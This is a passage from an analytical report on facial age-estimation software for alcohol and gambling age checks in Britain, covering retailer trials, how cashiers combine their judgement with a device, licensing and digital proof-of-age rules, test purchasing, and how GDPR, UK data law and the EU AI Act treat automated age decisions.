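The five-week pause casts doubt on the claim that machines are consistent. One careless cashier affects the sales at her own till, but a wrong setting can affect every till in the chain until somebody notices. Still, the fault would have to be very bad to cancel the benefit of replacing poor checks. Suppose again that staff serve 25 percent of under-age customers and working software clears 1 percent. Faulty software that cleared everybody would have to go unnoticed for nearly 13 weeks of the year before the shop did worse than with staff alone. If staff serve only 5 percent, about two weeks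 would be enough. The retailers don't say what their fault was or whether it wrongly cleared anyone, but they say technical problems led to no sales to minors. They want to be able to switch the software off remotely and immediately.

The trial doesn't support the suppliers' case on violence. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group found no perceivable effect on staff safety and had too little data to say whether abuse had fallen. Yoti says Asda's staff made about 314 fewer age checks a day, which should have led to fewer arguments. The group also reports that the technology identified 100 percent of the customers who needed an age check and that staff checks do worse, but it gives no figure for staff.

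### When people and machines decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared in tasks where people had to make decisions, and when the AI was better than the people to begin with. When the people were better, the combination tended to beat both. In the face-matching experiments, which fit this pattern, people using an aid that was right on 97.6 percent of pairs were right on only 83.5 percent.

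Those face-matching scores count all mistakes equally, so they don't by themselves justify taking the cashier out of the decision. In an age check, one kind of mistake delays an adult by a few seconds and another lets a child buy alcohol. The rule for combining two judgements can reduce one kind while increasing the other.

Suppose a device misses 2 percent of 17-year-olds and challenges 14 percent of adults, roughly the rates of one of the best algorithms at a challenge age of 25. A cashier on her own misses 25 percent of 17-year-olds and challenges 10 percent of adults. Their mistakes are unrelated, and one customer in twenty is 17. The cashier's figures are invented, but the ranking of the results doesn't depend much on them.

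| Who gets asked for proof | 17-year-olds not asked | Adults asked | Correct decisions overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone the device flags | 2% | 14% | 86.6% |
| Anyone the cashier doubts | 25% | 10% | 89.3% |
| Anyone whom either one suspects | 0.5% | 22.6% | 78.5% |
| Only those whom both suspect | 26.5% | 1.4% | 97.3% |

The last rule is easily the most accurate overall and the third is the least accurate, but the order is exactly reversed when the rules are ranked by how well they keep alcohol from 17-year-olds. If the device and the cashier tended to make the same mistakes, the cashier would catch fewer of the customers the device misses, which would narrow the gap between the first and third rules. The third could still never let more children through than the first.

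A shop ends up with the fourth rule if a cashier feels free to ignore red lights. That rule lets slightly more 17-year-olds through than a cashier with no device. So she should defer to a red light and ask for proof even if she thinks the customer is obviously 30. On a green light she should keep her own judgement and ask if she has doubts. If she defers to green lights as well, she is following the first rule, which on these figures is still far better than working without the device.

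It is not known whether cashiers behave like this. One of the nine trials could have begun to answer the question. ITL put its advisory device in three Leeds shops from February to May 2022, but the Home Office describes how the device worked without giving any results.

### What staff notice and a camera doesn't

A sale can be wrong even when the age estimate is right. In Britain it is illegal to sell alcohol to someone who is drunk, and an adult may be buying for a child outside. The software has no way of detecting either. In the 2022 trial, the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group says, staff spotted the attempts and stopped the sales. (Elsewhere in the same report, it says that the stores reported no attempts to buy for someone else, so it is unclear how much staff had to spot.)

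People aren't naturally good at this either. Swedish researchers have sent actors pretending to be very drunk into licensed premises. *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises* reports that staff refused service in only 5 percent of attempts in 1996, 70 percent in 2001, with a prevention programme under way, and 76.7 percent of 146 attempts in 2016. *Compliance to the Alcohol Law* reports that bars at music festivals served similar actors in 14 of 52 attempts, although most of the bars were calm at the time. In both studies the server stood face to face with the customer, while an employee minding a row of self-checkouts sees less.

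Retailers argue that cameras free staff to watch for drunkenness and for adults buying on behalf of children. They report a marginal increase in refusals of drunk customers during the trial but give no numbers. Cameras could also make these problems harder to spot, because each of the 35,218 checks that Asda's staff no longer had to make would have brought an employee close enough to smell alcohol or see who was waiting by the door. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the shop keeps the employee or cuts the job. Tesco's lockers had less of this problem because customers had ordered in advance and needed a car to get there, not because of the software.

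An employee can also catch a customer who is trying to fool the camera. Yoti says it upgraded its protection against held-up photographs and videos during the trial, and the retailers say they need the remote switch in case "another anti-spoofing loophole" comes to light, so there had apparently been at least one already. A customer who holds a photograph up to a checkout looks odd to anyone who glances over, which is a reason to keep an employee nearby even if she always defers to the software on age.

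### The comparison that should decide

The most useful comparison is between the number of under-age customers who leave with alcohol from shops with the cameras and the number who do so from similar shops without them. The count would cover all these customers however they were checked, including those who refuse the camera and those an employee serves after misreading a card. Comparing the software's accuracy with people's settles little, because cashiers often don't act on what they see and customers can choose who checks them.

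The test would need to assign shops at random and use the same challenge age in both groups, or it would partly measure the difference between a challenge age of 25 and one of 30. The shops without cameras should get regular test purchases and training, paid for with the money the cameras would have cost. Supervised under-age testers could make the purchases, as in Upper Austria. Some adult testers should pretend to be drunk or to be buying for a teenager standing nearby.

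Such a trial wouldn't have to be huge. If staff alone served 25 percent of the testers and the cameras cut that to 15 percent, about 250 test purchases in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be somewhat higher, because repeat visits to the same shop provide less information than visits to different shops. The total would still be a tiny fraction of the visits Serve Legal makes in a year.

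After a consultation in 2024, the UK government decided that businesses in England and Wales may not use age estimation in alcohol sales "even for testing purposes", according to its *Age Verification Public Consultation Government Response*. But the British Retail Consortium said in 2022 that shops could already use digital age checks for tobacco, knives and medicines, and German grocers use them for wine, so a retailer could run a test in those sales instead.

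Until someone runs the trial, the existing evidence favours deference in some shops and not in others. Where staff fail to ask one customer in four for ID, a good algorithm with a seven-year margin would probably protect children better, even if staff never questioned its approvals. This assumes that under-age customers couldn't opt out of the automated check. In a shop that tests its staff often and acts on the results, the gain would be much smaller, and a poor algorithm or an unnoticed fault could turn it into a loss.

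## What licensing and gambling regulators require

The government says that supermarkets in England and Wales cannot defer to a machine's estimate of a customer's age when selling alcohol. Since September 2026, however, the law has let shops accept proof of age on a customer's phone, provided that a machine rather than the cashier checks it.

Both positions build on an older rule. Every licence to sell alcohol comes with mandatory conditions, which the law firm TLT explains in *Digital age verification now in force* (2026). The premises must have a policy that requires anyone who appears to be under 18, or under an older age named in the policy, to produce identification. Challenge 25 is one such policy, and the retailer chooses the age of 25. The check therefore has two steps: deciding whether the customer looks young enough to ask, and deciding whether the proof is good enough. The conditions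 specify what counts as proof but leave the first step to the seller's impression of the customer.

### What the 2024 consultation asked

Between January and March 2024 the government asked whether new technology should help decide who is old enough to buy alcohol. It received 251 complete responses from licensing authorities, the drinks trade, police, technology companies, members of the public and others. The published results, *Alcohol licensing* (2024), don't separate these groups, so it is unclear how much of the support came from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

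| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers may prove their age with a certified digital identity | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Certified age estimation and similar technology may assist with age verification | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Technology should only assist, and a person must make the final decision where it suggests that a customer may be under age | 68% | 20% | 13% |

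The government's summary describes the 56 percent as favouring the technology "as proof of age", but the question asked only whether it should "assist with age verification". A device that prompts a cashier to ask for a card would do that, and a respondent could easily support such a device without accepting the technology as proof of age.

The third question has a bigger gap. It is about who should decide when the technology suggests that a customer may be under age, and it leaves out the customers the technology clears, including every underage customer it clears by mistake. A self-checkout would give the 68 percent what they asked for if it called an employee to each flagged customer and sold to everyone else without an employee seeing them. The rule only ensures that a person can approve a sale to someone the machine has flagged.

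Respondents also chose a minimum challenge age for such systems. The most popular answer was 25, chosen by 35 percent, while 21 percent chose 21 and 16 percent chose 18. In the earlier worked example, the software wrongly passed 10 percent of customers who had just turned 17 when the challenge age was 21, and 37 percent when it was 18. So more than a third of respondents picked a setting at which the software would make many mistakes, and a rule that sends flagged customers to staff would catch none of those mistakes.

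In December 2024 the government accepted digital identities but refused to allow age estimation "at this time". It had no framework covering all age assurance technology, and the trust framework it was putting into law, a set of standards for digital identity services, didn't cover estimation. In its response, the government mentioned respondents' worries about accuracy, privacy and the effect on protected groups, but didn't give them as reasons for the refusal, so the ban isn't evidence that the software does worse than cashiers.

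Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, thought the exclusion was a mistake and pointed to the supermarket trials of 2022, according to Biometric Update's *UK pubs to accept digital ID for age assurance by Christmas 2025*. He had a commercial interest, and the government had good reason to want standards first, because some algorithms did badly in NIST's tests. The ban on testing is harder to defend, because a standard for shops would have to draw on results from shops, and the government has stopped alcohol sellers from producing any.

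### Why a cashier may not judge a phone

Digital proof of age for alcohol sales took longer than expected. In January 2026 the Home Office was still working out the requirements, according to *Progress towards enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol sales* (2026) by the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), which runs the government's digital identity policy. The Home Office laid an Order before Parliament on 30 June, and it came into force on 15 September.

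Until then, a proof of age for alcohol had to carry a hologram or an ultraviolet mark, which ruled out phones. Shops could already accept digital proof for other restricted products, as Professional Security's *Digital proof of age call* notes. For alcohol, the Order requires the premises to have an agreement with a registered provider of digital verification services, according to OfDIA's *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026). The provider must be able to confirm that the customer is over the age limit and that the proof belongs to the person presenting it. It must also have verified the underlying identity to at least a "medium" level of confidence, as defined in government guidance.

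At the till, the customer might show a QR code for staff to scan, or tap their phone against a reader. The staff's device then shows that the customer has passed, according to the Home Office's *New rules pave the way for businesses to adopt digital proof*. ACS tells convenience stores that they can scan the code with a separate smartphone or tablet, though it didn't expect most retailers to have the technology when the rules took effect. Neither shops nor customers have to use digital proof. Some shops can't yet accept it, because their licence conditions list the only acceptable forms of ID. TLT expects that these shops would need a minor variation of the licence first.

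A cashier who only looks at the customer's screen hasn't made a valid check. OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) explains that people can now easily make convincing copies of identity documents, websites and apps, so nobody can tell by looking whether one is genuine.

The consultation's respondents wanted a person to have the final say over a machine, but for digital proof of age the regulator requires a machine check rather than a visual one. The difference is reasonable because the cashier and the scanner have different evidence. With a physical card, the cashier can tilt it to check the hologram, which is hard to copy. On a phone, she sees only what the customer's screen displays, and a forger controls all of it, whereas the scanner can test whether the proof is authentic. Her opinion adds nothing as an independent check on digital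 proof, because she has no evidence of her own.

The cashier may still have to check that the phone belongs to the customer. OfDIA's *How can a business be confident that a digital proof of age* (2026) describes two ways to do this check. The provider's software can compare the customer's live face with a picture from when the proof was set up. Alternatively, the customer enters a PIN, the provider sends a photograph to the till, and the cashier compares it with the customer. OfDIA lets providers choose the method and expects them to deal with the risk that an older sibling lends a phone.

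Under the second method, the cashier, much like the volunteers in the face-matching experiments, has to compare two faces while a screen may already show that the customer has passed the age check. In Maryland, a "same person" label led volunteers to accept more mismatched pairs. A provider could reduce this effect by withholding the pass until the cashier has confirmed the photograph, though she would still find unfamiliar faces hard to match.

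### Which step lets children through

The Order improves the second step of the check, the examination of the proof. How much that helps depends on how often staff reach it. If staff ask a share $a$ of under-age customers for proof, and a share $q$ of those they ask get through with a borrowed, forged or misread document, the share who get served is

$$(1-a)+a\,q$$

Suppose that staff ask 75 percent of under-age customers for ID and that 10 percent of those asked get through. Staff would then serve 32.5 percent of under-age customers. Perfect checking of documents would lower that share to 25 percent. If staff asked 95 percent of under-age customers and checked documents no better than before, the share would fall to 14.5 percent.

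The 75 percent is close to the Serve Legal figure for Challenge 25 checks, but the 10 percent is a guess. If that guess is roughly right, the law in England and Wales allows the machine only at the step where it can help less. Upper Austria's test purchases suggest the opposite, because about half of the illegal sales there followed a check.

Even a perfect scanner would catch few borrowed documents while its use is optional. A 17-year-old with an older sister's driving licence has no reason to offer a phone instead, and the cashier will still judge the licence by eye. The Home Office says that certified services can help reduce the risk of fake or borrowed identification, but this applies only to the customers who use them, who are mostly adults with no reason to lie about their age. The supermarket trial had the same weakness because customers could refuse the camera.

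Incompatible apps could weaken the rule further. Government guidance recommends that providers make their schemes work together but doesn't require it, according to Professional Security. ACS wants shops to be able to accept every verified form of digital ID under a single contract. If a shop's scanner can't read a customer's app, a cashier with a queue may be tempted to look at the screen and serve the customer anyway.

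A retailer could also make appearance irrelevant by asking everybody for proof of age. OfDIA confirms that adults of any age may use a digital proof, whether or not they look young. Tony Allen, who heads the Age Check Certification Scheme, says in Biometric Update's *‘Policy intention is becoming much clearer’ on digital ID* that a self-checkout could therefore have customers of any age prove it digitally, without anybody first deciding who looks young. If the till required either a digital proof or a card, $a$ would be 100 percent, and older customers would have to find a phone or a card for every bottle of wine.

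### What supervision means at a self-checkout

OfDIA says that self-checkouts selling alcohol must not be completely unsupervised, because licence holders still have to refuse drunk customers and stop adults from buying for children. Proof of age doesn't show whether a customer is drunk or buying for a child. OfDIA's stated reason for supervision is therefore not to check the machine's verdict on age. Allen concludes from this that a human needn't take part in the age check itself, although somebody may have to supervise the sale.

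Where the age check is a verified digital proof, it makes sense for staff to watch for those problems instead. But OfDIA doesn't say how much supervision is enough, and leaves licence holders to work out how to meet their obligations. One employee minding a dozen tills while restocking a shelf wouldn't notice much, but she would presumably not count as "completely" absent.

### Prompting a challenge and proving an age

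MyCheckr uses a red and a green light to suggest which customers staff should ask for proof of age, but it doesn't prove age itself. Whether an English shop may use it for alcohol sales depends on whether the government's refusal to accept automated proof of age also covers devices that only prompt staff to ask. Officials have acted inconsistently, sometimes as though it does and sometimes as though it doesn't.

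The police scheme in Cumbria and Lancashire, which McConvey reported in August 2026, assumes that prompts are allowed. Asian Trader's *Cumbria and Lancashire police turn to MyCheckr to tackle underage sales*, which draws mainly on the supplier and the two forces, quotes Scott Adams, a Cumbria sergeant. He says officers show the device to off-licences that fail test purchases and ask them to start using it, and that using it shows the shops are "taking all reasonable steps". He also believes the device "removes human error".

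Lancashire has gone further. One Preston off-licence must now use ITL's device as a condition of its licence, after a review over persistent sales. Six days after McConvey's report, OfDIA published its answer that age estimation could not support alcohol sales and licence holders may not use other age assurance technology "even for testing purposes".

The government's wording mostly favours the stricter reading. "Support" is a broad term that would naturally include a prompt. Before asking what threshold such a device should have, the consultation described one that flags a young-looking customer so that another person can verify their age. The government then refused to allow estimation "as part of the age verification process". It would be odd if that refusal did not cover the one use the consultation had described.

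The legal basis for the stricter reading is less clear. The mandatory condition applies to people who appear to be under age and regulates the proof they must produce. It doesn't specify how a seller should judge whether a customer looks under age. OfDIA places estimation "outside the scope" of the Order, but that alone doesn't make the technology illegal. Neither the consultation response nor OfDIA's answers identify a provision that would stop a cashier from asking for a card because a light turned red. OfDIA separates the two steps when it says that Challenge 25 helps businesses decide when to request proof, while a digital proof is one way to provide it.

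The published answers don't distinguish between prompting an ID check and proving age, while the police do. McConvey (2026), in *Home Office provides answers on using digital ID to prove age*, described facial age estimation as still uncertain on the same day that he reported the police scheme. The Home Office's announcement of the Order in September didn't clarify the distinction. It quotes the supplier Luciditi, whose ID service is going into "assistive challenge 25 technologies". Luciditi doesn't say what those are, but a device like MyCheckr would fit the description.

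The distinction between prompt and proof isn't quite the one that matters for children, because a prompt can work in two ways.

| Use of the estimate | Whom the cashier asks for proof | Effect on sales to children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra prompt | Anyone who looks under 25 to her, and anyone the device flags | Fewer sales, if she stays as alert as before |
| Substitute for her judgement | Only those the device flags | Fewer or more, depending on whether the device beats her |
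| Substitute for proof | Nobody whom the device puts above the challenge age, even if she has doubts | More, since an old-looking 17-year-old can override her doubts |

The first use is easy to reconcile with the mandatory condition, because everyone who looks young to the seller still has to show ID. Under the second, a cashier can sell cider without checking ID to a customer who looks about 16, because the machine shows a green light. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that requires people who appear under age to produce identification. The third is plainly the use that the government has refused to allow.

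A regulator could permit the first use and forbid the others, but the same device on the same counter can be used for all of them. In the first use, unlike the second, the cashier still asks for ID if she has doubts when the light is green, and automation bias makes her less likely to do so. Removing the green light might help a little, but the omission errors in the flight simulations suggest that a cashier could still come to treat the absence of a red light as permission.

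The effect of the Preston licence condition depends on how it is read. According to Asian Trader, the shop has to use the device for every alcohol sale, together with a physical or digital proof of age. Taken literally, this means every customer must show proof, so the device's estimate doesn't affect the sale and a false pass does no harm. If only customers who get a red light must show proof, the device has replaced the cashier's judgement in a shop that had already proved bad at judging age. That may well be an improvement, but the government says it doesn't allow this use.

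Nightlife venues also use the device at the door to help decide who comes in. The ban covers the sale and supply of alcohol, so a door check may fall outside it, provided that bar staff still check anyone who looks young.

Selling alcohol to a child is an offence under section 146 of the Licensing Act, as Forecourt Trader explains to petrol stations with alcohol licences. Shops need a clear answer more than the police do, because a retailer that has bought a device on police advice will want to cite it if staff sell alcohol to a child. The statutory guidance for licensing authorities, which the Home Office says it has updated to reflect digital proof of age, is the obvious place to settle the matter. Allen expects much of the interpretation to come from barristers advising supermarkets and from Trading Standards officers, whose advice can give a chain a consistent answer across many councils.

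### Test purchases and gambling premises

A test purchase measures the outcome, regardless of who decides whether to sell. In February 2026, officers in Lancashire sent two 15-year-old volunteers to nine shops and pubs after complaints from the public. One sold them a bottle of alcohol without the required check, and it had been caught selling to children before, according to Lancashire Police's *Underage test purchasing operations carried out across Preston and South Ribble* (2026). The law exempts police and Trading Standards from the ban on sending a child to buy alcohol, as Heart of the South West Trading Standards' *Police and trading standards join forces to tackle underage alcohol sales* (2022) explains. Retailers' own tests generally use adults who look young, such as the testers aged 18 and 19 in the supermarket trial.

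A single test visit is weak evidence about a shop. A shop that serves a quarter of under-age testers will pass one visit 75 percent of the time and four in a row 32 percent of the time. It takes 11 visits to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to misjudge the police scheme. Officers give the device to shops that have just failed a test. If those shops serve a quarter of testers, three in four of them would pass the next visit even if they never used the device, and this would look like a large improvement. The forces could measure the device's effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the shops that fail and revisiting all of them. If the national ban on testing applies to prompts, it forbids that experiment, even though shops already have the devices.

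Gambling operators in Great Britain have a firmer duty to test their age checks. The Gambling Commission, which licenses casinos, betting shops, bingo halls and arcades, requires them to carry out test purchases or take part in a shared programme. This has applied to the smallest operators since August 2024. The Commission's code also says that staff should check the age of anyone who appears to be under 25, up from 21. Operators may use age estimation but don't have to.

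The two rules work well together. The code makes staff responsible for judging a customer's appearance, so the device's approval doesn't excuse an employee who thinks a customer looks 20. The test purchases show whether employees act on their own judgement when the device's result differs from it. Alcohol retailers in England and Wales have no equivalent duty under the mandatory conditions, although the big chains pay for such tests anyway.

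Test programmes need some redesign when shops use age-estimation software. Sending one tester to 100 betting shops normally samples the judgement of 100 employees. If all the shops use the same software, it samples one program's estimate of the same face 100 times, with only the light and camera angle varying. A tester whose age the software estimates at 27 will get a green light in almost every shop, and one estimated at 19 will get it in almost none. To measure how often its software gives false passes, an operator therefore needs many different testers, including people from groups whose ages the algorithms tend to overestimate. It also needs to test many shops, mainly to find out what staff do after the light comes on.

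### Rules in other countries

The English and Welsh conditions don't apply in Scotland, which has its own licensing law that fixes the challenge age for alcohol at 25 instead of leaving it to the retailer. MHouse first tried ITL's device in Scottish stores.

The United States sets a higher challenge age for tobacco. Since September 2024, the Food and Drug Administration has required retailers to check photo identification for every tobacco buyer under 30, although the legal minimum is 21. The rule is based on the customer's actual age, not apparent age as in Britain. A cashier who sells cigarettes to a 28-year-old who looks 35 without checking identification has therefore broken the rule, even though the customer was old enough to buy them.

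That makes an estimate much less useful. On the assumptions of the worked example, software that waived the ID check at an estimated age of 30 would wrongly waive it for 37 percent of customers who had just turned 29. Reducing that to 0.5 percent would require a threshold of about 37 years. A shop using that threshold would still check a large share of its customers and might find it simpler to check them all. However, the nine-year gap between the legal limit and the age for compulsory ID protects teenagers well against misjudgements by cashiers or machines.

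Several European countries have chosen verification over estimation, mostly for remote sales. Biometric Update reports that Denmark, Germany, Austria and Switzerland require digital age verification for online alcohol sales. Croatia is introducing a system in which buyers confirm they are over 18 with a QR code from a state app. Greece applies the EU's age certification system to customers buying tobacco and alcohol.

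Germany's rules on shop sales are less specific. Its Youth Protection Act requires traders to check a customer's age in cases of doubt but doesn't define how the doubt should arise, so a checkout camera can do the first sorting, as at Edeka Jäger. The Act is stricter about vending machines. A machine in business premises may sell alcohol only if technical devices or constant supervision ensure that children can't get the drinks. Either safeguard is enough, whereas an English self-checkout needs some supervision even after a registered service has confirmed that the customer is an adult.

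## What the law requires of human involvement

Licensing rules are meant to keep alcohol away from children. Data protection law protects the customers whose faces the software analyses, including adults it wrongly rejects. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. The UK had the same article until February 2026, when more permissive rules replaced it. Neither version mentions age checks. The standard examples are refused loans and automated recruitment, so a business has to work out whether the rules also cover its age check.

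### Decisions without a person

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out the conditions of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The article applies only if all of these are true:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a business can break the rule even if no customer objects. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A business that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards, and the CJEU expects these to include the same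 rights.

None of the exceptions fits age checks well. A shop with staff would struggle to show that it needs a camera to sell wine, since an employee could look at an ID card instead. Consent is more promising where the customer has a real choice, as at the self-checkout in Waltershofen. But the shop asks for consent before it knows whether the customer is a child, and according to the GDPR's preamble, automated decisions with significant effects "should not concern a child". In its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025), the EDPB accepts limited exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary to protect a child's welfare. Keeping children off a pornography site seems likely to qualify.

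### When a score is already the decision

Lawyers usually call the CJEU's ruling the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency at its centre. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

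The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from clear that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of what banks did. Anyone making the same argument about age estimates would therefore need evidence of how operators use them.

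Some online age checks closely resemble the SCHUFA case. A platform that buys checks from a supplier may receive only a pass or a fail. If it turns away everyone who fails, the supplier's result determines the outcome, and only the supplier can explain it. On the CJEU's reasoning, the supplier would then be making the decision and would owe the person meaningful information about the logic involved, provided the effect on them was significant enough.

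The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker for a cashier who always follows the device. If she asks for a card whenever the light is red and never otherwise, the device determines whom she asks, but she still uses the card to decide whom to refuse. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, nearly three red lights in four were for adults. If all those adults carry proof of age, most red lights end in a sale, whereas almost every poor credit score ended in a refusal. The comparison is stronger for an adult without a card, because the estimate is then the only reason she can't buy the wine.

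Green lights are different, because a cashier who never questions them leaves the decision to the device. This would be hard to prove from sales records. With one false pass in 860 green lights, a cashier who checked every cleared customer's card would agree with the device 99.9 percent of the time, almost as often as one who never checked. A court would need to know what the cashier does when a customer with a green light looks 15. A case is also unlikely, because the right to object belongs to the teenager who was wrongly cleared, and that teenager wanted to buy the cider.

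### Whether the effect is significant

Refusing to sell someone a bottle of wine is probably not significant enough for Article 22, because a customer who is old enough can usually fetch an ID card or go to another shop. The EDPB considers that fully automated age assurance online can have legal effects, for instance on freedom of expression, or at least affect people significantly. It adds that the effect varies with the content or service.

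The UK uses the same phrase, "similarly significant". Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026), lists areas of life to consider when assessing automated decision-making (ADM). They include a person's finances, employment, education, housing, reputation and access to essential services. The table applies these tests to four cases.

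| What the software does | Significant? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds a sale of wine | Probably not | The customer can show a card |
| Keeps a new user off a pornography site | Uncertain | Adults lose access to lawful content, but may have other ways to prove their age |
| Locks an existing social media account | Often | The user may lose contacts, messages or income |
| Rejects a loan applicant as under age | Yes | The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example |

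The loan is a realistic example, since the European Commission includes personal loans and credit cards among the services that may use age estimation. Whether being locked out of a social media account is significant depends on the user. A self-employed hairdresser could lose her bookings, while someone who opened an account last week would hardly notice. The ICO advises businesses to apply the safeguards to every decision unless they can reliably tell which people it will affect significantly. A large platform can't, so it would have to treat every lock-out as significant.

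### The UK's replacement rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D. The TLT lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A business may now make most significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

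The law is stricter where a decision uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The business then needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Biometric data is in this category only when it is used to identify someone uniquely. The stricter rules therefore apply to software that identifies a person by matching a selfie with a passport photograph, but normally shouldn't apply to software that only estimates an age from a selfie, because it doesn't identify anyone.

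Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO expects the person involved to do the following:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data on which the system based its result.

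The ICO wants human involvement in every decision before it takes effect, with a record of what the person did. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count, and neither do occasional spot checks. If a till called an employee to a random 5 percent of the customers it cleared, the other 95 percent of clearances would therefore be solely automated.

A cashier who asks for ID nearly meets these criteria. She has the authority to stop the sale and uses it before the customer pays. She would probably fall short on training, since few shops can tell their staff how often the software wrongly clears a 17-year-old. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

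The criteria don't require the reviewer to have any evidence that the machine lacked. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, and it probably is, because a manager can tell from a list of times whether someone was late. But a reviewer can't read a person's age from a selfie in the same way, so a review of an age estimate could meet every criterion and still miss most of the software's errors.

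Some automated age checks don't involve a decision as the ICO defines it. The ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has set, such as a till that accepts only certain payment cards. Software that calculates an age from a date of birth and compares it with 18 appears to do much the same. Estimating an age from a face requires evaluating the customer, so it is more likely to count as a decision, even though a manager chose the challenge age.

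### Challenging a wrong age

A person may be able to challenge an age estimate even if its effects aren't significant. The ICO's *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance*, written for online services and still based on the old Article 22, requires services to provide prominent, accessible tools for challenging inaccurate age decisions. The ICO bases this requirement on the general duties to treat people fairly and to keep accurate data. Services should also record an estimated age as an estimate. If the software estimates that a 27-year-old woman is 16, her record shouldn't state that she is 16.

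These duties would do little for a customer at a self-checkout that deletes the photograph straight away, since the shop has no record to correct. In practice, the customer can show an ID card instead. The ICO's *Age assurance methods* describes a similar arrangement for online services. A service with a limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25 lets users estimated to be under 25 choose a second check, using a credit card, an official document or a mobile phone account. The service must also let people challenge the result.

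The ICO's advice also covers false passes. The ICO asks services to consider how a child mistaken for an adult by the software, or the child's parent, can correct the error. This relies on somebody asking for a correction, and parents may not know that their child has an account. The ICO also asks services to consider whether the potential harm justifies monitoring all users to find children who got through. Monitoring doesn't depend on a complaint, but it would include every adult too.

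The statement the EDPB adopted in February 2025 covers online age checks, including those for buying age-restricted products. The EDPB expects services to offer redress to users whose age they get wrong and, when several companies take part in a check, to make clear whom users should contact. Services should also regularly assess whether the methods they buy from others work as intended. For children, the EDPB recommends measures such as alternative methods, redress and, "where applicable", human intervention. A service could therefore meet many of these expectations by offering a better second method rather than human intervention.

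The EDPB's advice on privacy makes a second method even more attractive. The EDPB suggests that a service may need to learn only whether a user is over or under the age limit, and it regards keeping no record of the data used in the check as a valuable safeguard. A service that follows this advice has no selfie for a reviewer to look at when a user complains, but it can still correct a mistake by checking the user again with different evidence.

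### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The training in the flight simulations showed that awareness alone has limited value.

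Article 26 requires deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also follow the supplier's instructions for these systems and monitor how they perform. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them significantly.

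None of this would apply to an ordinary age check if the European Commission's current view holds. The Act treats software that sorts people by their biometric data as high-risk if it infers "sensitive or protected" characteristics. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission interprets these as the characteristics that Article 9 of the GDPR protects, which include ethnic origin and health but not age. The draft expressly puts age estimation outside the high-risk group, whether it controls access to a website, a building or a tobacco machine. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft the same way.

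The Commission has the better argument for its narrower reading, because the Act's preamble ties the phrase "sensitive or protected" characteristics to Article 9 of the GDPR. But a preamble can't override the articles of a law, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. There is still a case for the wider reading, since EU discrimination law protects people against unfair treatment because of their age. On that reading, software that infers age from a face is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warns that its examples may change. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), expected the final version by the end of 2026.

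Even on the wider reading, some devices might be exempt. The Act exempts systems that only prepare for a person's assessment, unless they profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or interests. The European Commission considers that simply classifying people by age isn't necessarily profiling. The supplier of an advisory device could therefore argue that the device only helps a cashier decide whom to ask, though the supplier would have to document that argument and register the system. The supplier of a self-checkout couldn't make this argument if the machine completes the sale by itself.

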